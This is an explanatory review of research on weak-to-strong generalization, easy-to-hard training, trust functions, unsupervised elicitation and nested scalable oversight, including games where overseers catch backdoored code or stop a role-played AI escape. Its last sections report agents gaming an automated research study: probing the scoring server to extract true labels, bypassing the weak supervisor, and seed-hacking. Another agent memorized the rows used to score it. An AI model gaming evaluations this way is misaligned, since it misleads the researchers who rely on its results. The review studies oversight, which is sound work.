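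The student could also be less accurate than its supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often has this result when the test data differs from the training data. Decomposition carries this risk because the subquestions in a hard task may be quite different from those in the training set. A student that got 93% of the parts right instead of 95% would lower the chance of a fully correct result from 60% to 48%. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions must cover all the subquestions people will ask, and they leave the system's designers to ensure this.

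Correcting the answers to individual parts also doesn't fix a bad split. If the person never asks about maintenance, perfect answers to the other questions won't reveal the missing cost. A student could only fix this at the imitation step, where it learns from answers to the whole question. In the ten-part example, 40% of those answers are wrong, and the student would have to correct three-quarters of them to reach 90%. The student may also know much less about the whole task than about its parts, which would leave less knowledge for the labels to elicit.

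### Can noise stop the student from copying errors?

Ansh Radhakrishnan's protocol adds random noise to the labels at the imitation step. A simple Bayesian calculation suggests why this might work and why it might not.

Suppose the assisted person consistently underestimates maintenance costs, which gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. The student is deciding between the correct rule and the person's habit, and its pretraining gives the correct rule a head start of 1,000 to 1. The two rules differ only on the disputed questions. If the developers flip a fraction q of the labels at random, and the student knows q, each disputed label moves the log-odds towards the person's habit by an average of

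(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q) / q)

With 20% of the labels flipped, this is 0.83. The head start is ln(1,000), or 6.9, so about eight disputed questions cancel it, which takes roughly 80 training questions. With 40% flipped, it takes about 850. Noise therefore delays imitation, which could help when the dataset is small or training stops early. With 10,000 questions, the student would learn the person's habit at either noise level. This fits the tests by Burns and colleagues, in which noise reduced copying early in training but didn't make the final student more accurate.

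*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that if both the pretrained model and the weak labels are biased, training on a mixture of the two won't generally converge on the right answer, even with more labels. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

Varying how people split the task might work better. One person may forget maintenance and another may forget disruption to the city, so the labels would no longer all contain the same mistake. The remaining mistakes would be less regular, and so harder for the student to learn. Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors less similar to them, but in ordinary amplification only the person can contribute anything the student lacks. Radhakrishnan's protocol uses a separate, weaker model as the assistant, which could add some knowledge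 but will also make more mistakes.

### Has anyone tested decomposition with weak-to-strong training?

Lang and colleagues listed combining task decomposition with weak-to-strong generalization as future work in their January 2025 paper on debate. No experiment on it appears to have been published since. To test it, researchers would have a weak supervisor split tasks and delegate the parts, train a stronger model on the results, and measure whether that model corrects the errors in them.

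*DC-W2S* (2026) comes close to extending weak supervision through task decomposition. For biology problems, it uses weak labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. It selects the most useful examples from the noisy labels. This is weak-to-strong training on small units of work, but the method doesn't delegate the steps or combine the results into a stronger supervisor.

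*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trains a strong model on a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks. It arranges the attempts in a tree and searches for the best combination of steps across them. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, the strong model outperformed the ceiling model when trained on six attempts per task. So recombining weak work can produce good training data, at least on tasks where one can compare attempts. But the weak model attempted each task as a whole, and no supervisor divided it into subtasks.

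### Do chains of models help?

A chain of models does not require splitting the task. Burns and colleagues tested a chain called bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on. They used two intermediate models between the original supervisor and the final student.

| Task | What happens to PGR as the gap widens, without a chain | Effect of bootstrapping |
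|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Falls | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Language tasks | Rises or stays about the same | Small improvement in preliminary tests |
| Reward modelling | Rises or stays about the same | No improvement in preliminary tests |

In chess, when the smallest models supervised the student directly, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with a chain of models it kept rising. Burns and colleagues find the pattern across tasks unsurprising, since smaller steps between supervisor and student should help most on tasks where large gaps hurt performance.

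That explanation seems incomplete, because a chain should help even if PGR doesn't depend on the gap. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceilings of the next three models are 70%, 80% and 90%, and PGR is always 0.5. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly, that model scores 75%. If each model instead trains the next, the three score 65%, 72.5% and about 81%.

The gains are probably smaller in practice because the intermediate models have inherited errors. The published PGRs come from supervisors trained on ground truth, whose errors may be hard for a student to copy. An intermediate model has already learned some of its supervisor's errors, so the next student, which is usually from the same family, can probably learn them too. Burns and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Developers could filter the labels at each step of the chain, as *Trust Functions* does.

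Sang and colleagues propose a longer-running version called recursive weak-to-strong generalization. Once people can no longer supervise usefully even with AI help, the strongest aligned model takes over as an automated evaluator and supervises the next model. That model then becomes the new evaluator, so each evaluator is never more than one generation behind the model it supervises. The tasks should get harder as the models get stronger.

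Sang and colleagues base their case for small gaps partly on their GPT-2 experiments, in which better labels from an ensemble of small supervisors improved the medium-sized student by 1.9 points, the large one by 1.2 and the extra-large one not at all. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of the trend. The experiments tested only ways of improving the original supervisor, not the recursive scheme. That scheme also depends on each student being well aligned before it becomes the evaluator, because its mistakes become the next student's training data.

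### What if each model tries to defeat its overseer?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of models would succeed against uncooperative models. In this process, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next.

They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

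P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's Elo − overseer's Elo) / 400))

They measured general ability separately, using each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, and used them to calculate the chance that every step of a chain succeeds. The table gives their estimates for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's response about 91% of the time.

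| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses would be right about half the time.

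Adding steps makes each contest easier, but the overseer has to win all of them. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, the target model is 500 points more capable, and skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. In a single step, the target has a 300-point advantage and the overseer wins 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, the opponent's advantage falls to 50 points at each step, so the overseer wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, the overseer wins each step 55% of the time but wins all three only 16% of the time. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is usually best.

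Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and calculated the results for chains. They acknowledge that errors in a real chain may depend on one another. They also treat a model as a fully trustworthy overseer once it has lost its own contest, though losing a game of Mafia would not make a model trustworthy. No model in the games trains on its overseer's judgements, so the estimates leave out the errors a student might inherit or correct, and they can't be compared with the PGRs from bootstrapping.

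## Can reliable labels on easy problems replace weak labels on hard ones?

Most of the methods so far train the strong model on answers that may be wrong. Easy-to-hard training avoids this by using only problems that people can answer reliably. Suppose developers want a model that finds security flaws in code. They can buy labels for 1,000 short programs, all correct, or labels for 1,000 large programs, with a fifth of the labels wrong. The labels for the short programs contain no mistakes for the model to copy, but the programs may have none of the flaws that arise when many components interact. The large programs have such flaws, but the labels miss some, perhaps the same kind every time.

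### How much does easy data help on hard problems?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If a model gets 50% with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on correctly labelled hard questions, its SGR is 80%. SGR isn't comparable with PGR, which starts from the weak supervisor's score rather than the untrained strong model's.

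The study used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, plus one based on how difficult each question was for models to learn. The measures often differed on which questions were hardest. The table shows some of the splits.

| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, five subjects | Science, maths and computing | High school | College |
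| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia that combines several facts | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps |
| GSM8K | School maths | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

With Llama 2 70B, eight or ten easy examples in the prompt closed 70% to 100% of the gap. A model can't learn college physics from ten high-school questions, so it must already have learned most of what it needed. Hase and colleagues also interpret the result as elicitation, and acknowledge that the models may have memorized some of the test answers. The result doesn't show that easy examples would help with problems the model has not learned to solve.

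The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, SGR was 74% after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade ones. The school questions came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU, so some of the loss may come from the change of dataset.

Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data if enough of the hard labels are wrong. The researchers assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, and found that easy data worked better on MMLU once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Those rates are plausible, since experts get at least 28% of some graduate-level science questions wrong. But the researchers set the error rates themselves, so the break-even point could be different for the systematic mistakes people make.

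### Are the same problems easy for people and models?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They rated questions by which models could answer them, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the formula used to estimate difficulty, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one additional point of ability raises that to 73%. Researchers fitted the formula to the results of thousands of models on six datasets, then sorted each dataset into ten bins of increasing difficulty. They finetuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. Finetuning helped most on neighbouring bins and less on more distant ones, where some models did worse than before finetuning.

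Both results can be right, because the two teams sorted questions differently. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between their ratings and most human measures of difficulty. For instance, the number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A training set that people consider easy therefore probably includes many questions that are hard for models, which makes the difference in difficulty between it and the hard set smaller than it looks.

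Difficulty for humans matters more for oversight because it determines which questions people can label, so the results from Hase and colleagues are still relevant. But if a future task is hard for both people and models, labels on easy problems may help much less than their experiments suggest.

Research on newer training methods doesn't settle whether reliable labels on easy problems are enough. According to Kordi and colleagues, Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on only the hardest examples worked better than using all of them. This is useful only to a developer who has the answers to those examples. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Training on grade-school maths and training on very advanced maths gave final scores within two points of each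 other, and a broader mix of problems usually did better than either. The teacher also gave feedback on the advanced problems, so the experiment doesn't show that human labels on easy problems would be enough.

### Can a reward model trained on easy problems judge hard ones?

Evaluating a solution is often easier than producing one, so skill at evaluation may carry over to hard problems better than skill at producing solutions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a dataset of problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained on problems and solutions from levels 1–3 and treated levels 4–5 as problems without known answers.

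The main tool was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To answer a hard problem, a language model writes many solutions, and each solution's weight is the product of its step scores. The method then adds up the weights of the solutions that reach each final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with weights of 0.6 and 0.7. A majority vote would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by 1.3 to 0.4.

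Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. In a similar test on programming, a reward model also improved results. A 34B model trained on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with a single sampled program, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on the same problems chose the best of 16 programs. On competition problems, the rate rose from 0% to 3%, which is only three problems out of 100.

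The overall scores make the reinforcement learning results look more impressive than they are. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models on problems of all difficulty levels, and on the hard ones the only reward came from the reward model trained on easy problems. The table shows the results for two sets of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
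| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K, after | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, before | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath, after | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath, finetuned on all five levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Judging from the percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so reinforcement learning solved about seven more hard problems with PRM800K and three more with MetaMath, compared with 41 and 23 more easy ones. The model trained with easy supervision beat the one finetuned on all five levels, but most of its gains were on easy problems, the kind people had already labelled. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, which requires answers to hard problems.

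With DPO, a different training algorithm, accuracy on hard problems was 16.0% after training on easy problems alone but 10.7% after training on easy and hard problems together. The reward model may be good enough to choose among existing solutions but not good enough to train against, a weakness that also appeared when DeepMind trained a model against a weak judge.

### How should developers spend a labelling budget?

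Developers can also buy a mixture of correct and weak labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels, which came from a half-billion-parameter model, at $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels first, then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mixture they found at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

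| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

For $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. The model learns the task from the weak labels, and the correct ones then improve its answers. Larger models need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels were not always enough for the 8B model, while 256 brought out most of a 70B model's knowledge. If this trend continues, a small number of expert labels may be more useful than a very large number of weak ones for training a highly capable student.

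The correct labels in these experiments covered the same tasks as the weak ones. A developer whose only reliable labels are on easy problems has to decide whether to train last on those or on the weakly labelled hard problems. Finishing with the hard problems keeps training focused on the hard task, but the student may learn the supervisor's errors. Finishing with the easy problems might correct some of those errors, though the bin experiments suggest that it could also lower performance on the hardest problems. Mallen and Belrose did not test either order with problems of different difficulty.

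A theoretical result supports using both reliable labels on easy problems and weak labels on hard ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* models the pretrained model's knowledge as a mixture of hidden concepts, which appear in different proportions in the new task. Under its assumptions, neither the original data nor the weak labels is enough alone. An idealized procedure can recover the right answer from both by working out how the weak labels distort each concept, but training on the two together can't. If we treat easy problems as the original data, the result applies only when hard problems use the same concepts in different proportions, not when they require new ones.

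### How do trust functions select labels?

Developers can use their reliable labels to find out which weak labels to believe. In *Trust Functions*, the researchers do this in four steps:

1. A weak teacher answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from those activations whether the answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
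4. The teacher answers new questions, the network scores the answers, and a strong student trains on those with the highest scores.

For example, the teacher might write equally fluent solutions to two new maths problems. If the network gives the solutions trust scores of 0.95 and 0.30, the student probably receives only the first.

The table compares students trained on trusted labels with students trained on the same number of random weak labels or correct labels. For maths, the researchers used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the labels.

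| Test | Teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
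| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B, 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The Llama result is the most convincing. The researchers added this test because Qwen models can improve even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are meaningless. They trained a trust function on GSM8K, an easier dataset, and used it to select weak labels for MATH problems. Random weak labels made the student worse, while the selected labels brought it within a point of the score it reached with correct labels. In the AIME experiments, trust scores added only 0.6 to 2.4 points to the gain from random weak labels.

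Leaked answers may have inflated the general knowledge results. The trust function trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU. That is many more than MMLU's own exam questions, so they probably came from its auxiliary training set, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust function then had to filter these two datasets, among others. It separated the Qwen teacher's right and wrong answers on these two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997. AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a pattern that leakage would explain.

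In chess, the trust function trained on labelled puzzles from the same source as the ones it filtered, so the experiment did not test transfer to harder problems. It is also misleading to say that the trusted labels beat ground truth, because the comparison group got correct labels on a different selection of puzzles. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles and replaced every label with the official answer, the 14B Qwen student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the source of the labels. Correct labels also helped the Qwen student much less than the slightly smaller OLMo student, which made that baseline easier to beat with Qwen.

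Using the method in practice requires some further ground truth. For general knowledge and maths, the researchers used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep. They also offer a way to choose a minimum trust score from a small set of correctly labelled target problems:

upper bound on the error rate = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of test labels above the minimum score, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 500 such labels, 5% of them wrong, and δ at 0.05, the bound is about 10.5%. With 1,000 labels it is 8.9%. In the researchers' demonstration, keeping the bound below 10% meant discarding about 84% of the weak labels.

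### Does filtering remove the hard cases?

A weak teacher's correct labels tend to be on problems it finds easy, so removing every wrong label also reduces the share of hard problems. Suppose a teacher labels 800 routine programs with 90% accuracy and 200 difficult ones with 20% accuracy. A filter that removes only the wrong labels leaves 720 routine programs and 40 difficult ones. The difficult share falls from 20% to about 5%, and those 40 are programs the teacher could already handle. The filter has removed most of the cases for which developers needed a stronger model.

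In the chess experiments, where each puzzle has a difficulty rating, the trust function selected easier puzzles than random sampling did. The researchers call this an implicit easy-first curriculum, although the trust function changes which puzzles the student sees, not their order. To separate the effect of easier puzzles from that of better labels, they also built a comparison set by randomly sampling weakly labeled puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the trusted set.

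| Training set | 1.7B student | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random weak labels, easier mix | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trusted weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

The easier mix helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones. Cleaner labels more than made up for this harm, but the largest student would probably have learned more from harder puzzles with equally good labels. This matters for oversight because future students will be further ahead of their supervisors. The harm may also not show up in an average test score, since a model can improve on common problems while getting worse on rare ones.

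*DC-W2S* keeps some of the difficult cases. It sorts reasoning steps into four groups, based on whether several weak supervisors agree about a step and whether they agree about similar steps. It then selects examples so that the groups are as close to equal in size as possible, because training mainly on undisputed or heavily disputed steps seems to hurt generalization. Some labels on the disputed steps will still be wrong. The supervisors also receive the correct final answer when they label each step, which people wouldn't have for a problem nobody can solve.

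Developers could also send the difficult cases to experts. Mallen and Belrose tested a version of this in which the student trains on weak labels and then gets correct labels for the examples it is least sure about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, but made no difference at most other budgets. Combining this method with trust scores would make sense. The student would train on the trusted labels, and experts would check a sample of the rejected ones, including some the student is confident about.

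### Can each student become the next teacher?

Burns and colleagues found that chains of models helped most in chess. *Trust Functions* adds filtering to such a chain, which starts with a 0.6B teacher and passes labels up through Qwen models of increasing size. The final 14B student scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B teacher's trusted labels. Without filtering, the chain raised the student's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Removing wrong labels at each step seems to prevent many errors from spreading.

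A trust function takes one particular teacher's activations as input, so each new teacher needs a new trust function and labelled data to train it. Chess has plenty of labelled puzzles for this. But in a chain of models that goes beyond human ability, reliable labels would cover a smaller and easier part of each new task, so each trust function would have to generalize further from the problems it was trained on.

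### Could models learn from equally hard problems that people can check?

Radhakrishnan suggests training on hard fields that people can already evaluate, such as cryptography, which would avoid relying on easy problems. Suppose developers train a model to propose encryption protocols and find attacks on them, and experts reward it for attacks that work and designs that survive scrutiny. The developers then ask it to review a plan for containing an untrusted AI system. Radhakrishnan chose cryptography because reviewing such a plan also means anticipating an intelligent opponent. The model would have to transfer its skills to a new subject, but not to harder problems.

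Researchers could also test the model they plan to deploy by running sandwiching experiments on it in a hard field with known answers. They would not have to extrapolate from a smaller model, but a model that can detect which field people can check could behave well only in that field.

Radhakrishnan isn't very familiar with cryptography and says the comparison may be wrong. He expects the transfer to work between cryptography and another area of computer science, but thinks a jump to population ethics could be harder than moving from easy problems to difficult ones. Cryptographic labels are also limited, because a working attack proves that a design is broken but a failure to find one doesn't prove that it is secure. And it is hard to show that two fields are equally difficult when nobody can evaluate work in one of them.

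The available evidence gives some reason to doubt his expectation that changing fields is the easier step. In *Trust Functions*, a network trained on MATH answers had an AUC of 0.83 on harder maths problems, but one trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice science questions. But chess and science questions are much less alike than two branches of computer security, and a small network that reads activations may transfer worse than a whole language model. A fairer test would train a model in one hard field, test it in a related one, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from moving from easy to hard problems within a single field.

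## Which methods do best when compared on the same task?

Published PGRs range from about zero to 100%, but they can't be used to rank the methods, because nearly every team chose its own models, tasks and baselines. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing several kinds of method on the same tasks with the same models. Two researchers tuned four existing methods by hand and recovered at most 23% of the gap. AI agents then found methods that recovered far more, but they searched for longer and could see their test scores as they worked.

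### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

PGR depends on the ceiling model as well as the student. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% and its student scores 70%. If the ceiling model scores 80%, PGR is 0.5. If the researchers train the ceiling model badly and it reaches only 75%, the same student's PGR rises to 0.67.

The lower end of the scale also varies, so DeepMind's 45% for training with a critic can't be compared with PGRs that use a weak supervisor's performance as the lower end.

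Some papers use the name for a different problem. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start with a 1.5B model that has learned maths through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They compare this model with its earlier self and push a stronger model in the direction of the change:

shift = log p(answer, after training) − log p(answer, before training)

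A 7B model improved from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, although the small model used in its training scored 51.3%. Imitating the small model directly lowered the 7B model's score to about 50%. The first method is a useful way to save compute, but its training signal came from verified answers, so its results can't be ranked against those from experiments where the supervisor was often wrong.

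Experiments also differ in whether they use true labels to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, and saved the true labels for the final test. Burns and colleagues got their best reward modelling scores with a stopping rule that needed true labels. A developer supervising a superhuman model could use EleutherAI's approach but couldn't use that rule.

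### Unsupervised elicitation

One of the methods in Anthropic's comparison does without a supervisor. Unsupervised elicitation has a pretrained model label the data itself, then trains the model on those labels. The best-known version is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced. It searches for a set of labels that fit together:

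1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely after seeing all the other labelled examples.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled "true".
4. Keep the new label if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

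The score is

U = α · Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the labels all follow one idea that the model recognizes, such as mathematical correctness. Labeling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, but the second term rules that out.

Models trained on ICM labels scored within about a percentage point of models trained on correct labels at checking maths solutions, spotting common misconceptions and guessing a blogger's gender. On the gender task, people scored 60% and ICM scored 80%. At judging preferences between assistant responses, models trained on ICM labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on individual human labels.

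Wen and colleagues also used a scalable version of ICM to train a reward model, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against it for 250,000 episodes. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. This is encouraging evidence on Leike's question of whether such reward models withstand optimization. But another reward model scored the assistants, and it could miss some of the same flaws as the first.

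ICM finds whatever concept is most prominent to the model, which may not be the one developers want. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Even a poor supervisor's labels would have contained some information about that preference.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on less artificial tasks. It compared unsupervised methods, easy-to-hard training and a combination of the two on Llama 3.1 models. Telling the model that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Given a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

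They then tested how well the methods could pick out malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. The easy-to-hard probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, was trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached an AUC of 0.87 with the 70B model, while no other method passed 0.75. With the 8B model, its AUC fell to 0.67.

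The combined probe was trained on correct labels for easy statements and on a consistency objective for unlabelled hard ones. The easy labels were meant to exclude irrelevant concepts like political leaning. Combinations sometimes did better than either method alone, but none did so reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, though they note that confidence losses resemble the unsupervised objectives they did test.

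### Anthropic's four baselines

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the technical account of the April study. The supervisor was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat), and the student was a base model with 4 billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). All three tasks were yes-or-no classification.

| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Additional test on different data |
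|---|---|---|
| Choose the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Check a maths solution | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Check a program | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The additional programming test is also a test of easy-to-hard generalization, since it uses harder problems than the training set.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods on the chat task:

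- **Weak labels:** the student trains on everything the supervisor labels.
- **Confident weak labels:** it trains only on labels the supervisor is sure about.
- **Unsupervised elicitation:** it trains on labels derived from its own answers before training.
- **Critic training:** reinforcement learning teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23, and the researchers put most of the baselines' scores across the three tasks at around 0.2. Critic training is the only one of the four baselines that helps the supervisor, and its PGR on chat was also no higher than 0.23.

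I wouldn't expect this ranking to hold for larger models.

A half-billion-parameter judge may be too weak to benefit from a critique, much as the 1.8B judge in Sang's experiment did not benefit from debate. In later experiments by Anthropic's agents, methods using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed at this size, though the researchers think these methods might work on more capable models.

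### What the agents found

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then took over. Each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction different from the others', and access to a shared forum, a shared code store and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.97, after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Agents given no separate directions settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human baseline.

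The write-up describes five of the methods. None of them is the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | PGR on chat | How it works | What it adds to the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | Trusts weak labels that agree with a "truth direction" inside the student, then rewards consistent answers | Unsupervised elicitation |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | The student's own prior opinion |
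| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representations | The student's sense of which examples are similar |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the supervisor's confident labels first, then on everything | Nothing beyond the supervisor's confidence |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Relabels the data with students trained on other parts of it, and softens labels that are hard to learn | The student's predictions and learning speed |

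The first method begins with contrast-consistent search, which looks inside the student for a direction along which "A is better" and "B is better" get confident, opposite scores. This needs no labels, except that the weak labels settle which end means "true". The student then trains briefly on a sample that favours weak labels matching this direction. After that, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that score well on

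fitness = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability that the first response is better, and p′ is the same probability after the two responses swap places. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the answers nearly agree and the fitness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If both are 0.9, the model is picking whichever response comes first, and the fitness falls to 0.16. A model that is consistently wrong would still score well, so the method depends on the earlier steps having directed the student to the right concept.

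The EM posterior method corrects the supervisor's labels by combining them with the student's own predictions, based on how reliable the supervisor is on similar examples. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on examples like this, Bayes' rule lowers A's chance to 61%. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 21%. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions are used to help re-estimate the supervisor's reliability.

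The three highest-scoring of these five methods all combine weak supervision with information already in the strong model. None of the five gives the supervisor a debate, a critique or a smaller question to answer.

### Did the agents improve the method or the score?

The human baseline doesn't allow a fair comparison of methods. The two researchers spent a week tuning four known techniques, while the agents spent 800 hours inventing and testing new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

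Repeated submissions inflate the top score even when nobody cheats. If 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5 and random variation adds or subtracts about 0.05, the best will typically score about 0.63. Inflation of this size can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes small differences near the top meaningless.

Some agents cheated. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to test them, or identified which model had written each one and how often that model was right. Others tried many random seeds and built on whichever happened to score best. Agents also extracted true labels from the server by changing their prediction on a single example and checking whether the PGR rose. A cap on submissions stopped this only when it was extreme, such as about ten submissions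 across hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the tasks.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different field, using recordings of Quran recitation.

According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one of two coding agents memorized the rows used to score it. After the researchers told the agents about a held-out test, that agent stopped memorizing and the apparent gap between the two disappeared.

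Transfer to new tasks is therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers moved two of the methods from chat to the other tasks, where they could retune settings but not change the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

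### The trial on a production model

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, using data on which chat responses people found more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

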